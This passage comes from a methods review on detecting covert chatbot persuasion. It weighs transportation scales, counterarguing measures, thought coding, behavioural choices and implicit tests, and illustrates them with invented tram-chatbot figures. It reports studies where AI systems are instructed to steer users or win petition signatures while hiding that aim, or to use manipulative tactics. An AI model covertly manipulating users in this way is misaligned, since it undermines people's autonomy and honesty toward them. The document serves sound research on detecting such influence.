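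Ranking stories by the emotional item can put them in the wrong order of persuasiveness. In the science-funding experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose doctors cured her cancer with a new therapy. Its readers rated their emotional response at 4.57 on average, compared with 4.02 among people who wrote their own stories. Yet the writers ended up slightly more supportive of science funding.

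The experiments don't show that co-written stories influence people covertly, because participants knew the general scenario beforehand and could reject every suggestion. The researchers point out that someone else could use the same system without telling people the scenario, and could make it steer more strongly.

### Testing the scale as a detector

Transportation scores measure how gripping a story is, not whether it changes anyone's mind. The invented figures below are for four versions of the tram chatbot. Two versions tell a story about commuting and two list facts. In each pair, one version favours the tram.

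| Version | Transportation | Support for the tram afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Story that favours the tram | 5.0 | 52 |
| Story that favours neither option | 4.9 | 46 |
| Facts that favour the tram | 3.1 | 51 |
| Facts that favour neither option | 3.0 | 46 |

The slant moves opinions by 6 points in the story and 5 in the list of facts, but it changes transportation by only 0.1 in each. Using a story instead of a list changes transportation by 1.9. An evaluator who relied only on transportation scores would therefore suspect the unslanted story and miss the slanted list.

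The scale also fails to separate noticed from unnoticed influence, because it has no item about noticing influence. The closest part of the original version covers losing awareness of one's surroundings. But a person who doesn't hear the phone ring during a film about a seatbelt saving someone's life may still know that the film is meant to persuade her to wear one. Two users can both score 5.0 for the story about Marta even if one thinks it is a charming example and the other thinks the tram company must have paid for it.

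A user's immersion might still indicate indirectly whether they noticed an attempt to persuade them. Green and Appel describe research in which people who found story-based adverts cheesy or oversentimental were less transported by them, and in which a warning about persuasion worked partly by lowering transportation. A user who notices that the tram story is meant to persuade them may therefore score lower, but so may one who was tired, in a noisy room or finds it hard to picture things, and the score can't distinguish between these causes.

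The experiments with the As-If Machine suggest that an open question is better than a transportation scale at detecting whether participants noticed steering. The researchers asked participants what had been ineffective. In the science-funding experiment, the largest group of substantive complaints (34.6%) was about suggestions that took the story where the writer didn't want it to go. Another 21.1% were about the AI repeatedly pulling the story back to the scenario. These participants had noticed a form of steering that none of the four transportation items could have recorded.

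The scale also fits ordinary chat badly. A story needs characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that link those events, and the original tram conversation has none of these. Users asked whether they "wanted to learn how the narrative ended" would probably still choose a number, so the evaluator would get an average that looks normal but means very little. One advantage of the scale is that people answer it after the chat, so it can't disturb the conversation. Measures taken during a story, such as heart rate, capture only parts of immersion.

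### Where the scale is useful

The scale suits conversations that contain a story, such as role-play, personal testimonials or a tale the user and chatbot write together. Letting people choose what happens doesn't seem to reduce immersion. Green and Appel report that readers of an interactive novel about medical ethics were as transported as readers of a conventional version.

In those settings, the scale can help explain an effect that the evaluator has already established by random assignment. Suppose the story about Marta moves people 6 points and the same information without a story moves them 2. Higher transportation scores in the story group would confirm that the story absorbed people as intended. If both groups scored the same, the evaluator would look for another explanation, such as the story being easier to remember.

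The wording needs some changes for a chat, along the lines that Ashkinaze and colleagues chose for their writers.

| Short-form item | Possible wording for a story told in a chat |
|---|---|
| Picturing oneself in the scene | I could picture myself in the events of the story |
| Mental involvement | I was mentally involved in the story during the chat |
| Wanting to know the ending | I wanted to learn how the story would continue |
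| Emotional effect | The story affected me emotionally |
| Vivid images of two characters | Keep these only if every user meets the same characters |

Dropping items lowers reliability somewhat. If six items have a reliability of 0.83, four equally good ones would have about 0.76. The evaluator should recalculate reliability for her own users, because reworded items may work less well than the originals. She also needs control users who got a story of similar length without the slant, because the items would make no sense to users whose conversation was about, for example, travel tips.

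Like the awareness questions, the transportation questions should come after the opinion questions. They should also come after the open questions about the purpose of the study and the assistant's answers, because a user who has just rated her mental images of Marta may say that the study was about storytelling instead of giving a more revealing answer.

The questions about felt closeness are easier to adapt for chats without a story. In the science-funding experiment, one of them was "I can clearly imagine how cuts to scientific funding could affect me, personally". A version about a tram line makes sense to someone who has read only facts and to someone who has had no chat at all, so the evaluator can ask everyone in the experiment and compare the groups. This question can't show whether the user noticed any steering either.

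## Using counterarguing measures

If absorbed readers are easier to persuade because they argue less, an evaluator could measure how much users argue. Counterarguing means having thoughts that dispute a message, such as "trams are too expensive" while a chatbot describes how quiet the streets would be with trams. Most of these thoughts go unspoken, so researchers ask about them afterwards. A user who changed her mind without voicing or thinking of any objection may not have realised there was anything to object to.

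### Why silence might be a sign of covert influence

The theory starts from reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. People who feel that someone is trying to take away a choice push back to recover it, sometimes by disagreeing silently. *Narratives’ Impacts on Attitudes* (2021) gives the example of a Hindu who reads an article calling Buddhism the only rational faith and argues with it in her head to restore her confidence in Hinduism.

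People are unlikely to argue against influence they don't notice. Green and Clark, whom the same paper cites, suggested in 2013 that people may not argue with a brief favourable portrayal of smoking because they may not realise that it is persuading them. Users could fail to argue with the tram chatbot's warm paragraph about quiet streets for the same reason.

Even if people never object to persuasion they don't notice, a lack of objections doesn't show that persuasion went unnoticed, because people stay silent for many other reasons. Objecting also doesn't guarantee that someone's view will stay the same. The woman in the tram conversation might think about the cost throughout and still finish 10 points more in favor of the tram. Valli and Nai (2022) treat resistance as a process worth studying in its own right rather than as the opposite of persuasion.

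### Rating scales

The quickest way to measure counterarguing is to ask people how much of it they did. Many researchers use or adapt four items by Robin Nabi and colleagues. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) used them in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, where 480 American smokers rated statements such as "I was looking for flaws in the message" on a five-point scale. The average score was 2.27 (SD = 0.89) and the reliability was 0.70. By the calculation used earlier for transportation, the typical random error in one person's score is 0.89 × √0.30, or about 0.49 points. A smoker with an average score could therefore have a true score from about 1.3 to 3.2, almost half the scale.

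Some counterarguing scales are more reliable partly because they measure something simpler, such as agreement. In *Competing with big business*, a study of messages about alcohol and sugary drinks, the scale had a reliability of 0.86. Two of its four items were about agreeing with the speaker and accepting the arguments, and the researchers reversed those answers before averaging. Agreeing with the speaker therefore lowered a participant's counterarguing score, whether or not they had considered any objections.

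The wording also assumes that people can tell what a message is arguing for. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, a study of fiction about conspiracies, introduced new items because the existing ones were designed for openly persuasive messages. The tram chatbot raises the same difficulty, because a user who saw no recommendation can't report disagreeing with one. An evaluator could instead use a matched pair of items, such as "I thought of reasons why a tram might be a bad idea" and the same statement about bus lanes. Users of the unmodified model can answer both, and neither item reveals which option the chatbot favoured.

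### Listing and coding thoughts

In thought listing, people write down what went through their minds, and someone then codes each thought. Chang and colleagues gave smokers eight boxes, asked for one thought in each, and had the smokers mark each thought as for the message, against it, or neutral. Other researchers have assistants code the thoughts. People who code their own thoughts know whether "who will pay for it?" was an objection or plain curiosity, but nobody can check whether they code consistently with other people.

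Below is an invented list from the woman in the tram conversation, coded by whether each thought supports the tram.

| Thought | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Less traffic noise would be lovely" | For | Names a benefit |
| "Buses here never turn up on time" | For | A complaint about buses supports the tram |
| "Who's going to pay for the tracks?" | Against | The question implies a doubt |
| "The building work would kill the high street" | Against | Names a cost |
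| "I need to phone the dentist" | Neutral | Irrelevant |
| "It had a lot more to say about trams" | Neutral | About the chatbot, not the tram |

*Think Unique*, a study of resistance to persuasion, used an index that subtracts opposing thoughts from favourable ones and divides by the total number of thoughts. Here that gives (2 − 2) / 6 = 0, a balanced list. Chang and colleagues divided favourable thoughts by opposing thoughts plus one, which gives 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. Their ratio also depends on how many thoughts people list. Someone with six favourable thoughts and two opposing ones scores 2.0, and someone with three and one scores 1.5, although the balance is the same and the first index gives both 0.5.

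The last thought on the list is the most useful one for detecting covert influence, but it is discarded under the standard codes. It suggests that she noticed the slant before anyone asked about bias. A coder who counted it as an objection would change the first index from 0 to −0.17 without recording what she had noticed. Evaluators should give remarks about the chatbot's balance or motives a separate code.

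Two people should code at least a sample of the thoughts, again without knowing which chatbot each user talked to. Their agreement needs correcting for luck, because two coders who label at random will sometimes match. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of thoughts on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 thoughts, and each labels 40 as for, 20 as against and 40 as neutral. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36 of them, so kappa is 0.44 / 0.64, or about 0.69. Raw percentages look better. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, reported about 92% agreement between a human and an AI model that coded a chatbot's tactics, but that figure includes some matches by luck.

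*Measuring Counterargument*, a review of the techniques, also covers check-off lists, where people tick the thoughts they recognise as theirs, and mechanical measures of the body. Some of these measures track covert oral behaviour, the faint activity of the speech muscles during silent language tasks. Bodily and brain signals don't rely on people remembering or admitting what they thought. But an evaluator would still have to show that a particular signal indicated disagreement rather than interest, and few could collect it from thousands of people chatting at home.

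### When asking for objections changes the attitude

Asking participants for thoughts of any kind is fairly harmless compared with asking for objections. In *Think Unique*, participants had to list up to four counterarguments to a proposal, and the researchers noted that such instructions are effective at making people resist persuasion. An evaluator who used them would make her participants more resistant to the influence she wanted to measure.

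Asking for more objections can also make some people more favourable to the position they are arguing against. Walter and Cohen (2019), in *When less is more and more is less*, ran two experiments, with 392 and 210 people, using a personal testimonial in favour of physician-assisted suicide. Some participants had to list two counterarguments and others seven. Compared with listing two, listing seven made people who enjoy effortful thinking more favourable to assisted suicide and made those who don't much enjoy it less favourable.

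Walter and Cohen had expected that difficulty might have this effect. Someone who struggles to find a sixth and seventh objection may conclude that there aren't many good ones. People who think less about the task presumably don't draw that conclusion and go by the number of objections they listed. A long list of objections can therefore go with either more or less support, depending on who wrote it and how hard it was to write.

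Counterarguing may also affect how certain people are of their views. In an experiment in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, people who believed they had counterargued strong arguments were about half a standard deviation more certain of their attitudes than people who believed they had counterargued weak ones.

Thought listing should therefore follow the opinion questions, and the instructions should ask users to list whatever came to mind, without setting a target number. Eight empty boxes may look like a target even when the instructions set none. Chang and colleagues put the list before their questions about health risks and quitting. Every group did the same task, so the comparisons between messages are still fair unless listing affected some groups more than others. If the evaluator plans to ask for opinions again a week later, a random half of the users can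 skip the list.

### How the scores behave

Ratcliff and Sun found that stories reduced counterarguing slightly on average (a correlation of −0.13), but the effect varied a good deal between studies. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, tested the same two messages in favor of public investment in childcare on three sets of Americans. One told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find good care they can afford, and the other made the case without characters or a plot. The table shows average scores on seven-point scales.

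| Sample | People | Transportation, story | Transportation, no story | Counterarguing, story | Counterarguing, no story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National panel of adults | 1,747 | 5.07 | 5.21 | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| State legislators | 297 | 4.81 | 4.82 | 3.45 | 2.93 |
| Volunteers from a research website | 500 | 5.30 | 4.95 | 2.63 | 2.73 |

The theory predicts that people will find the story more absorbing than the plain message. Only the website volunteers did, and even they argued with both messages about equally. The national panel and the legislators argued more with the story than with the plain message. Yet in the national panel, the story raised support for the policies among people who had initially opposed them. An evaluator who relied on the measures of absorption and counterarguing would have concluded that the story was the weaker message for that audience.

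Xu and colleagues think differences between the audiences are the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out timing, because the website volunteers took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on the message. This removed a third of the national panel but only 5% of the volunteers, so the groups may also have differed in attentiveness. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't use a result from one group of users to predict which way scores on the scale will move in another.

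In the same data, counterarguing scores overlapped with plain disagreement. Their correlation with support for the policies was −0.66 in the national panel, −0.72 among the volunteers and −0.88 among the legislators. Random error in both measures weakens such correlations. To correct for this, the legislators' figure can be divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, √(0.93 × 0.95), which gives about −0.94, so the counterarguing scale was close to being a second measure of their opposition to the policy.

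Scores predict *change* in attitudes much less well. In *Narratives’ Impacts on Attitudes*, 171 students each read four 600-word stories about immigration, abortion, healthcare and the death penalty. Some stories looked like news and others like fiction, and half the students saw a label signalling that the stories were meant to persuade ("opinion editorial" or fiction "with a stance"). On average, attitudes moved 6.2 points towards the stories' positions on a 100-point scale, and the 116 students who returned two days later were still 3.6 points from where they had started. Students who argued more with the stories moved less, but the correlation was only −0.17, so counterarguing accounted for about 3% of the variation in attitude change.

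Neither the signal nor the fictional format detectably changed counterarguing. If people argue when they recognise persuasion, the signal should have increased it. However, students may have mostly guessed the persuasive intent without the signal. When they later rated example pages for intent to persuade, they gave pages with a signal 5.65 out of 7 and pages without one 5.32.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, a clearer disclosure increased counterarguing. Users who were told the chatbot's aim and instructions scored 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale (about 0.41 SD) than users who saw no disclosure. The story experiment, with 171 students in two groups, had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing an effect that large, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that people argue more when a disclosure gives them new information about the persuader's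 aim.

The smoking study is the best reason not to assume that people with low counterarguing scores failed to notice an attempt to influence them. Chang and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5 to write stop-smoking messages in a serious or a humorous tone, and a control essay on how the tobacco plant grows. Smokers argued less with the serious messages than with the control essay. But they also rated the serious messages higher than the essay on a scale of threats to their freedom, which included the statement "The message tried to manipulate me."

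### Why a low score is ambiguous

Two features of the smoking study could explain this. About three-quarters of the smokers were at least moderately interested in quitting, so many already agreed with the message. The messages also described lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this novelty made them hard to argue with.

Suppose that 60 of 100 users of the tram chatbot get low counterarguing scores, for the reasons in this invented breakdown.

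| Reason for the low score | Users | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| They already favoured the tram | 25 | Their opinion before the chat |
| They knew too little to object | 10 | Factual questions about transport before the chat |
| They paid little attention | 10 | Poor memory of what the chatbot told them |
| The slant gave them nothing obvious to dispute | 15 | They preferred buses, followed the chat and still moved |

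Only 15 of the 60, or 25%, are the people the evaluator is looking for. Excluding those who already favoured the tram raises the share to 15 of 35, or 43%. In practice this sorting would be less accurate, and selecting individuals after the chat has the same problems that Shanks described for awareness scores. Prior opinion is still worth measuring because it makes a large difference to counterarguing. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, users who started 50 points more favourable to a policy scored about 1.06 points lower on counterarguing, a much larger difference than telling people the chatbot's aim and instructions made.

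It is safer to compare randomly assigned groups. The figures below are invented averages for users who preferred bus lanes beforehand.

| Version of the chatbot | Counterarguing, from 1 to 7 | Support for the tram afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 2.8 | 33 |
| Hidden slant | 2.9 | 38 |
| Same slant, with the aim disclosed first | 3.8 | 35 |

The hidden slant moved users' opinions 5 points, but these users argued hardly more than users of the unmodified model. Users who knew the aim argued more and moved only 2 points. Differences in knowledge or earlier opinions can't explain why the hidden group scored 2.9 on counterarguing and the disclosed group 3.8. Closer reading might explain it, since a warning can make people concentrate. A few questions about what the chatbot wrote would help to check this. General distrust could also explain it, so some users of the unmodified model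 should get a warning too. Without the disclosed group, the study would be much less informative, because a score of 2.9 could just mean that users don't have strong feelings about buses.

### When users object out loud

Unlike a reader or viewer, a chatbot user can type an objection and get a reply. A scale that covers only silent arguing may miss these typed objections. A user who got good answers to every objection may also remember having had few objections.

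Users seem to leave most of their disagreement with a chatbot unsaid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched 1,500 people's messages for phrases such as "not convinced" and "I doubt", and found that 10% of people had used at least one. Those people averaged 4.58 on a seven-point counterarguing scale, compared with 3.61 for everyone else. The two measures are quite separate, so their agreement supports the scale. But 3.61 is close to the middle of the scale, so many people who typed none of the phrases reported some arguing in their heads. A phrase list will also miss objections such as "who's going to pay for it?" and can pick up "I don't think it matters", which may not be an objection. Users who learned the chatbot's aim also wrote slightly more messages, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0, which gave them more chances to use one of the phrases.

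Researchers can learn what users object to by reading the conversations. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of the published transcripts of DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello, Pennycook and Rand built in 2024 to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs. Some participants attacked the chatbot itself, treating it as a gullible person, which Wardle and colleagues call negative anthropomorphism. The examples they quote suggest codes that would also fit a chat about trams.

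| Code | What a DebunkBot participant wrote | Possible version in the tram chat |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the source | "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker" | "You'd say anything was a good idea" |
| Rejects the evidence | "I am not as quick to trust official government sources" | "Those figures come from the tram company" |
| Refuses to argue | "I can't argue with a computer" | "I'm not discussing this with a bot" |

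Counting these codes over a whole conversation loses their order, which matters because the chatbot replies to each message. Suppose the woman's first message points out that bus lanes are quicker to build, which coders mark as an objection to the content. The chatbot agrees, but adds that results vary between cities. Her second message asks who would pay for the tram, and coders mark this as an objection too, because their rule includes questions that imply doubt. The chatbot mentions national grants, she writes "fair enough", and the coders mark a concession. Her last two messages ask about the route. She stopped objecting halfway through, but the total of two objections in four messages makes her look quite resistant.

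For each objection, coders should record whether the user later repeated it, conceded it or dropped it. Dropped objections are the hardest to interpret, because the chatbot's reply may have persuaded the user or the user may have got bored. Suppose the steering chatbot and the unmodified model draw the same number of objections, but users of the steering chatbot concede twice as many. Neither a total count of objections nor a questionnaire would show that difference.

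An objection can even help the chatbot, because it shows what would have to change for the user to agree. DebunkBot had this kind of information from the start. Its instructions included the participant's belief rating, the participant's own explanation served as the opening message, and the chatbot had to use the participant's reasoning to persuade them. In chats like these, people who object may get the answers most likely to change their minds.

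Reading every transcript takes a long time, so researchers have begun to automate the coding of users' messages. Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, trained a model to label resisting strategies in conversations about persuasion and negotiation, and found that including these strategies helped in modelling how the conversations turned out. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and choose the one with the more argumentative human. They defined this as challenging the assistant, disputing what it wrote, demanding justification or offering counterarguments. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons. A statistical model then gave every user a score $\theta$, so that the chance of the judge picking user $i$ over user $j$ is

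$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Two users with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being judged the more argumentative, and a user who is one point ahead has a 73% chance. Comparing pairs avoids deciding how argumentative a "4 out of 7" is, but the scores are only relative. If every user in a study were docile, half of them would still score above average.

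DiGiuseppe and Robison scored dismissiveness separately from counterarguing. The stronger warning about political bias made people argue more but didn't make them noticeably more dismissive. A single measure of resistance would not have shown that they were engaging with the chatbot's case.

The chatbots that users resisted in these studies all openly disagreed with them, so we can infer little about how often people object to a slant they can barely see. Wardle and colleagues also found that resistance was most prominent among those most invested in a conspiracy theory, so comparing users who objected with users who didn't would mostly compare people with different starting beliefs.

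### Applying the three tests

Counterarguing scores are not a reliable measure of influence. In the national panel, the childcare story persuaded opponents but raised counterarguing scores. The serious stop-smoking messages lowered the scores, even though they increased smokers' sense of risk. A change in counterarguing alone doesn't show whether beliefs changed, or in which direction.

Counterarguing measures separate noticed from unnoticed influence better than transportation scores do. Telling users the chatbot's aim raised counterarguing by 0.41 SD. This is a clear difference between groups, but an individual's score is a poor guide to whether that person knew the aim. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user who knew the aim would outscore one who didn't only about 61% of the time. The disclosure also weakened the chatbot's effect, so some users may have reported more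 disagreement because they still opposed the policy. None of these studies compared obvious and hidden steering that changed users' beliefs by the same amount.

The method suits ordinary chat reasonably well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr only had to reword rating items slightly to use them after a live conversation, and coding what users typed doesn't disturb them. Users can infer from the rating items that there were flaws to find, so these items, like the transportation items, belong after the open question about the study's purpose. A thought list reveals much less, so it can come straight after the opinion questions, when a remark such as "it had a lot more to say about trams" is still the user's own idea.

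## Measuring choices, behaviour and indirect signs of belief

An opinion question can miss influence that shows up in other responses. The woman in the tram conversation may repeat her earlier rating because she remembers it, then sign a petition for the tram that she would have ignored the day before. The evaluator can detect this influence by also measuring outcomes other than her stated opinion of the tram, such as a choice, a donation or a list of what matters in the decision.

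### Choices with something at stake

Choices differ in how much they cost the person making them.

| Kind of choice | Example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Picking products in a mock shop | Nothing |
| Apparently paid | Giving part of a bonus to an invented charity | Money, as far as the user knows |
| Paid | Giving part of a bonus to a real charity | Money |
| Real action | Signing a petition with a name and email address | Effort and some privacy |

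Hypothetical choices are nearly as open to demand effects as opinion questions, because participants lose nothing by picking the option the researcher seems to want. When participants expect to receive what they choose, as in the book experiment, pleasing the researcher can mean giving up the option they prefer.

For the tram chatbot, the evaluator could give each user £1 to divide between a group campaigning for the tram and one campaigning for bus lanes. If users may also keep the money, she learns how much they care as well as which side they favour. She can cut the cost and still keep real money at stake by paying out the choices of only one in ten users, picked at random, and telling everyone so beforehand.

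*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used real petitions. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked either with an AI about a neutral topic or with an AI instructed to get their signature without revealing that aim. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as signing. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also made people 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's sponsor when they could switch it to another charity.

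An opinion question would have missed much of this. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause and the behaviour of people who did. In the second experiment, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was one of the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

The lack of correlation mentioned earlier between effects on opinions and effects on behaviour is weaker evidence. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.60 to 0.79, so a strong relationship remains possible.

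A behavioural measure can detect influence that an opinion question missed only if the choice offered doesn't depend on the participant's answer to that question. In the public policy task, Akbulut and colleagues offered each participant a petition that matched their final stated view, and counted signatures on the chatbot's side. Participants who still opposed the policy on the opinion scale never saw the petition supporting it, so the measure missed any who would have signed it. Offering everyone the same petition or the same pair of charities avoids this problem.

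Their health task shows the opposite gap, with opinions changing without a clear change in behaviour. Participants compared two invented food supplements, either by talking to a chatbot or by reading cards with a similar slant. The chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the researchers found no clear difference in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. In the finance task, the chatbots did make people more willing to stake a bonus on their investment plan.

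Studies that measure yes-or-no choices need large samples. If half the control group chooses the tram group, detecting a 5-percentage-point rise takes about 1,570 people in each condition by the earlier formula. Asking participants to make the choice beforehand as well could reduce this number, but it has the same drawbacks as asking for their opinion beforehand.

### What people do later

Donations made minutes after a chat measure its immediate effect on behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect either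 effect.

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, October 2026) measured choices and attitudes immediately and after two months. The study randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke aloud about sustainable consumption with a different animated avatar: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

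Before and after the conversations, everyone chose one product from each of four pairs. The products in each pair, such as two shampoos, had matched prices, but one had less packaging. Their score was the number of low-packaging choices. They also answered six questions about their environmental attitudes on a seven-point scale. The table gives differences from the group that had no conversation, after adjusting for earlier scores and personal characteristics. Asterisks mark differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

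| Group | Choices, same day (out of 4) | Attitudes, same day (1 to 7) | Choices, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.49* | 0.36* | 0.66* |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61* | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Emma Watson | 0.48* | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40* | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

All four avatars changed immediate choices, but only the whale changed attitudes, so an evaluator who measured only attitudes would have missed the effects of the other three. The unnamed woman used the same facts and much the same instructions as the text chatbot, so something about seeing, hearing or speaking to an avatar probably made the difference.

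The choices were hypothetical, though. Participants had just discussed packaging before choosing between products that differed in packaging, so they could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Even the group with no conversation made 0.57 more low-packaging choices the second time. None of the conversations detectably changed people's support for climate policies or how much of a study bonus they pledged to a climate cause.

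The follow-up is also hard to interpret because only 287 people returned, and participants could have another session with their assigned avatar in between. The result therefore doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months. Only the whale avatar was clearly ahead of the no-conversation group, but direct comparisons didn't show that it did better than the other avatars.

### Reasons, confidence and related beliefs

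Users' reasons for an opinion can change even when the opinion doesn't. To detect this, the evaluator can ask an open question such as "What should a city consider when choosing between a tram and bus lanes?" and count how often each group mentions quiet streets, cost or reliability. The question doesn't ask users what influenced them, so it avoids the problem that Nisbett and Wilson identified. Some users may just repeat what they have read, so asking again a few days later would help show whether the new reasons lasted.

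In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected written reasons before and after a chat about American defence spending. They analysed responses from 336 people, each of whom had talked with a chatbot that argued for lower spending, argued for higher spending or stayed neutral. All three chatbots were meant to give the same accurate facts, and the two persuasive ones appealed to careful use of public money.

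The outcome, which the researchers call a budget choice, was an opinion rating from 1 to 8 with nothing at stake. On average, ratings fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot favouring cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the one favouring increases. Compared with the neutral chatbot, only the one favouring increases had a clear effect, of 0.43 points. The researchers dropped 178 of the 514 people they recruited, including those who sent too few messages, so the groups they compared may no longer have been alike.

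The written reasons show changes that the ratings don't. One liberal rated defence spending 5 before talking to the chatbot that favoured increases, and said afterwards that "my choice hasn't changed at all". But this person's reasons had changed from the country's finances and the number of wars to cyber warfare and diplomacy. Wise and colleagues coded the reasons by 14 values, such as security and efficiency, and gave both statements the same codes. Evaluators therefore need narrower codes, such as "mentions cyber warfare", to detect new reasons.

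The ratings give little support to Wise and colleagues' further claim that chatbots often backfired when they clashed with people's values. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, 12 raised their rating, but so did 9 of 35 who talked to the neutral one. The researchers count 32 of 62 liberals as backfiring against the chatbot favouring increases, yet only 7 of the 62 lowered their rating and 32 did not change it. Some had started at the bottom of the scale and could only show stronger opposition in words, which is a good reason to collect both ratings and what people say.

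A user's complaint about a chatbot is poor evidence that it failed to influence them. In *Just the Facts*, people explained in free text why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. Among those whose belief in a conspiracy theory fell, 15.1% made at least one criticism of the AI. Criticism was more common among people who moved 20 points or less (22%) than among those who moved further (6%).

A user's confidence can change while her opinion stays the same. She may rate the tram 40 both before and after a conversation but go from 80% sure of that rating to 55%, which would make her easier to persuade next time. Researchers can measure this by adding one question about confidence after each opinion item.

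Evaluators can test whether an influence spread by measuring beliefs that never came up in the chat. For example, the tram chatbot might make users more willing to let the city borrow money, or less keen on cycle lanes. Wise and colleagues asked about five other areas of spending, including national security and schools, and found no clear differences between the chatbots. With about 110 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.38 SD or larger, so the study could have missed smaller spillovers. If answers to unrelated questions also shift, the evaluator should suspect a change in mood or in how people use the scale.

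### Implicit attitude tests

Implicit tests infer an attitude from speed or from small errors of judgement. Researchers usually use them to supplement what people report about themselves, according to *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025). The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the race version described in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), people sort faces and words with two keys, and typically respond faster when black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones.

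A tram version would show pictures of trams and buses mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words. Participants would press the same key for trams and pleasant words in one round, and the same key for buses and pleasant words in another. Someone who is faster in the first round associates pleasant things more strongly with trams than with buses.

The affect misattribution procedure uses judgements instead of response speed. A picture of a tram or a bus appears for less than a tenth of a second, followed by an unfamiliar symbol, often a Chinese character. The person is told to ignore the picture and rate the symbol as more or less pleasant than average. If symbols that follow trams get better ratings than symbols that follow buses, the person's feelings about trams have probably influenced the ratings.

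Both tests are fairly consistent within one sitting, with reliabilities of around 0.8, but the IAT is much less stable over time. Greenwald and Lai's 2020 review put the average correlation between two sittings at about 0.5. At that level, the test can't diagnose an individual, and detecting a given difference between groups takes about twice as many people as it would with a perfectly reliable measure.

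The tests predict behaviour weakly. A 2019 meta-analysis of 217 reports by Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of around 0.1 between IAT scores and behaviour towards social groups, although better-designed studies found stronger links. A 2012 meta-analysis by Cameron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 for the affect misattribution procedure and similar tasks. The IAT predicts political choices better, but a 2009 review by Greenwald and colleagues found that direct questions predicted them better still.

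Changing implicit scores may not change behaviour either. Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies in 2019 and found that researchers could shift the scores slightly, but there was no evidence that these shifts changed what people did.

The word "implicit" describes how the test measures an attitude, not whether the person is aware of the attitude or its source. Someone bitten by a dog may score as disliking dogs and know why. Hahn and colleagues found in 2014 that people could predict the pattern of their own IAT results quite well. Hughes and colleagues found in 2023 that effects on the affect misattribution procedure came largely from people who noticed that the pictures were swaying their ratings. A change in implicit scores after a tram chat would be another sign of influence, but the evaluator would still have to find out whether users had noticed the influence.

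### Signals from the body

In *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*, Correa, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied what happens before people donate. They recorded the brain and heart activity of 49 people watching a video of a storyteller describing an attack on a night cleaner. Viewers could then give up to $40 of their pay to a related charity, and 17 did, giving $6.74 on average.

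People who didn't donate had a different pattern of heartbeats during the story, which the researchers thought might be a sign of stress. Most of the other signals, including heart rate, didn't distinguish donors from non-donors. A statistical model combining the bodily measures accounted for 88% of the variation in donations, after adjusting for the number of predictors.

That figure is much less impressive than it seems, because the model used 19 predictors for 49 people. Nineteen columns of random numbers would be expected to account for about 40% (19/48) of the variation before adjustment. The adjustment corrects for the number of predictors, but not for the method having picked them because they fitted these particular donations. When the researchers put personality scores and opinions of the story into the same procedure alongside the bodily measures, the figure fell to 41%, although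 the model had more information to draw on. They did not test the model on new people. They warn that some of their models may fit chance patterns and ask for a replication with more participants. Two of them held shares in the company that made the sensors.

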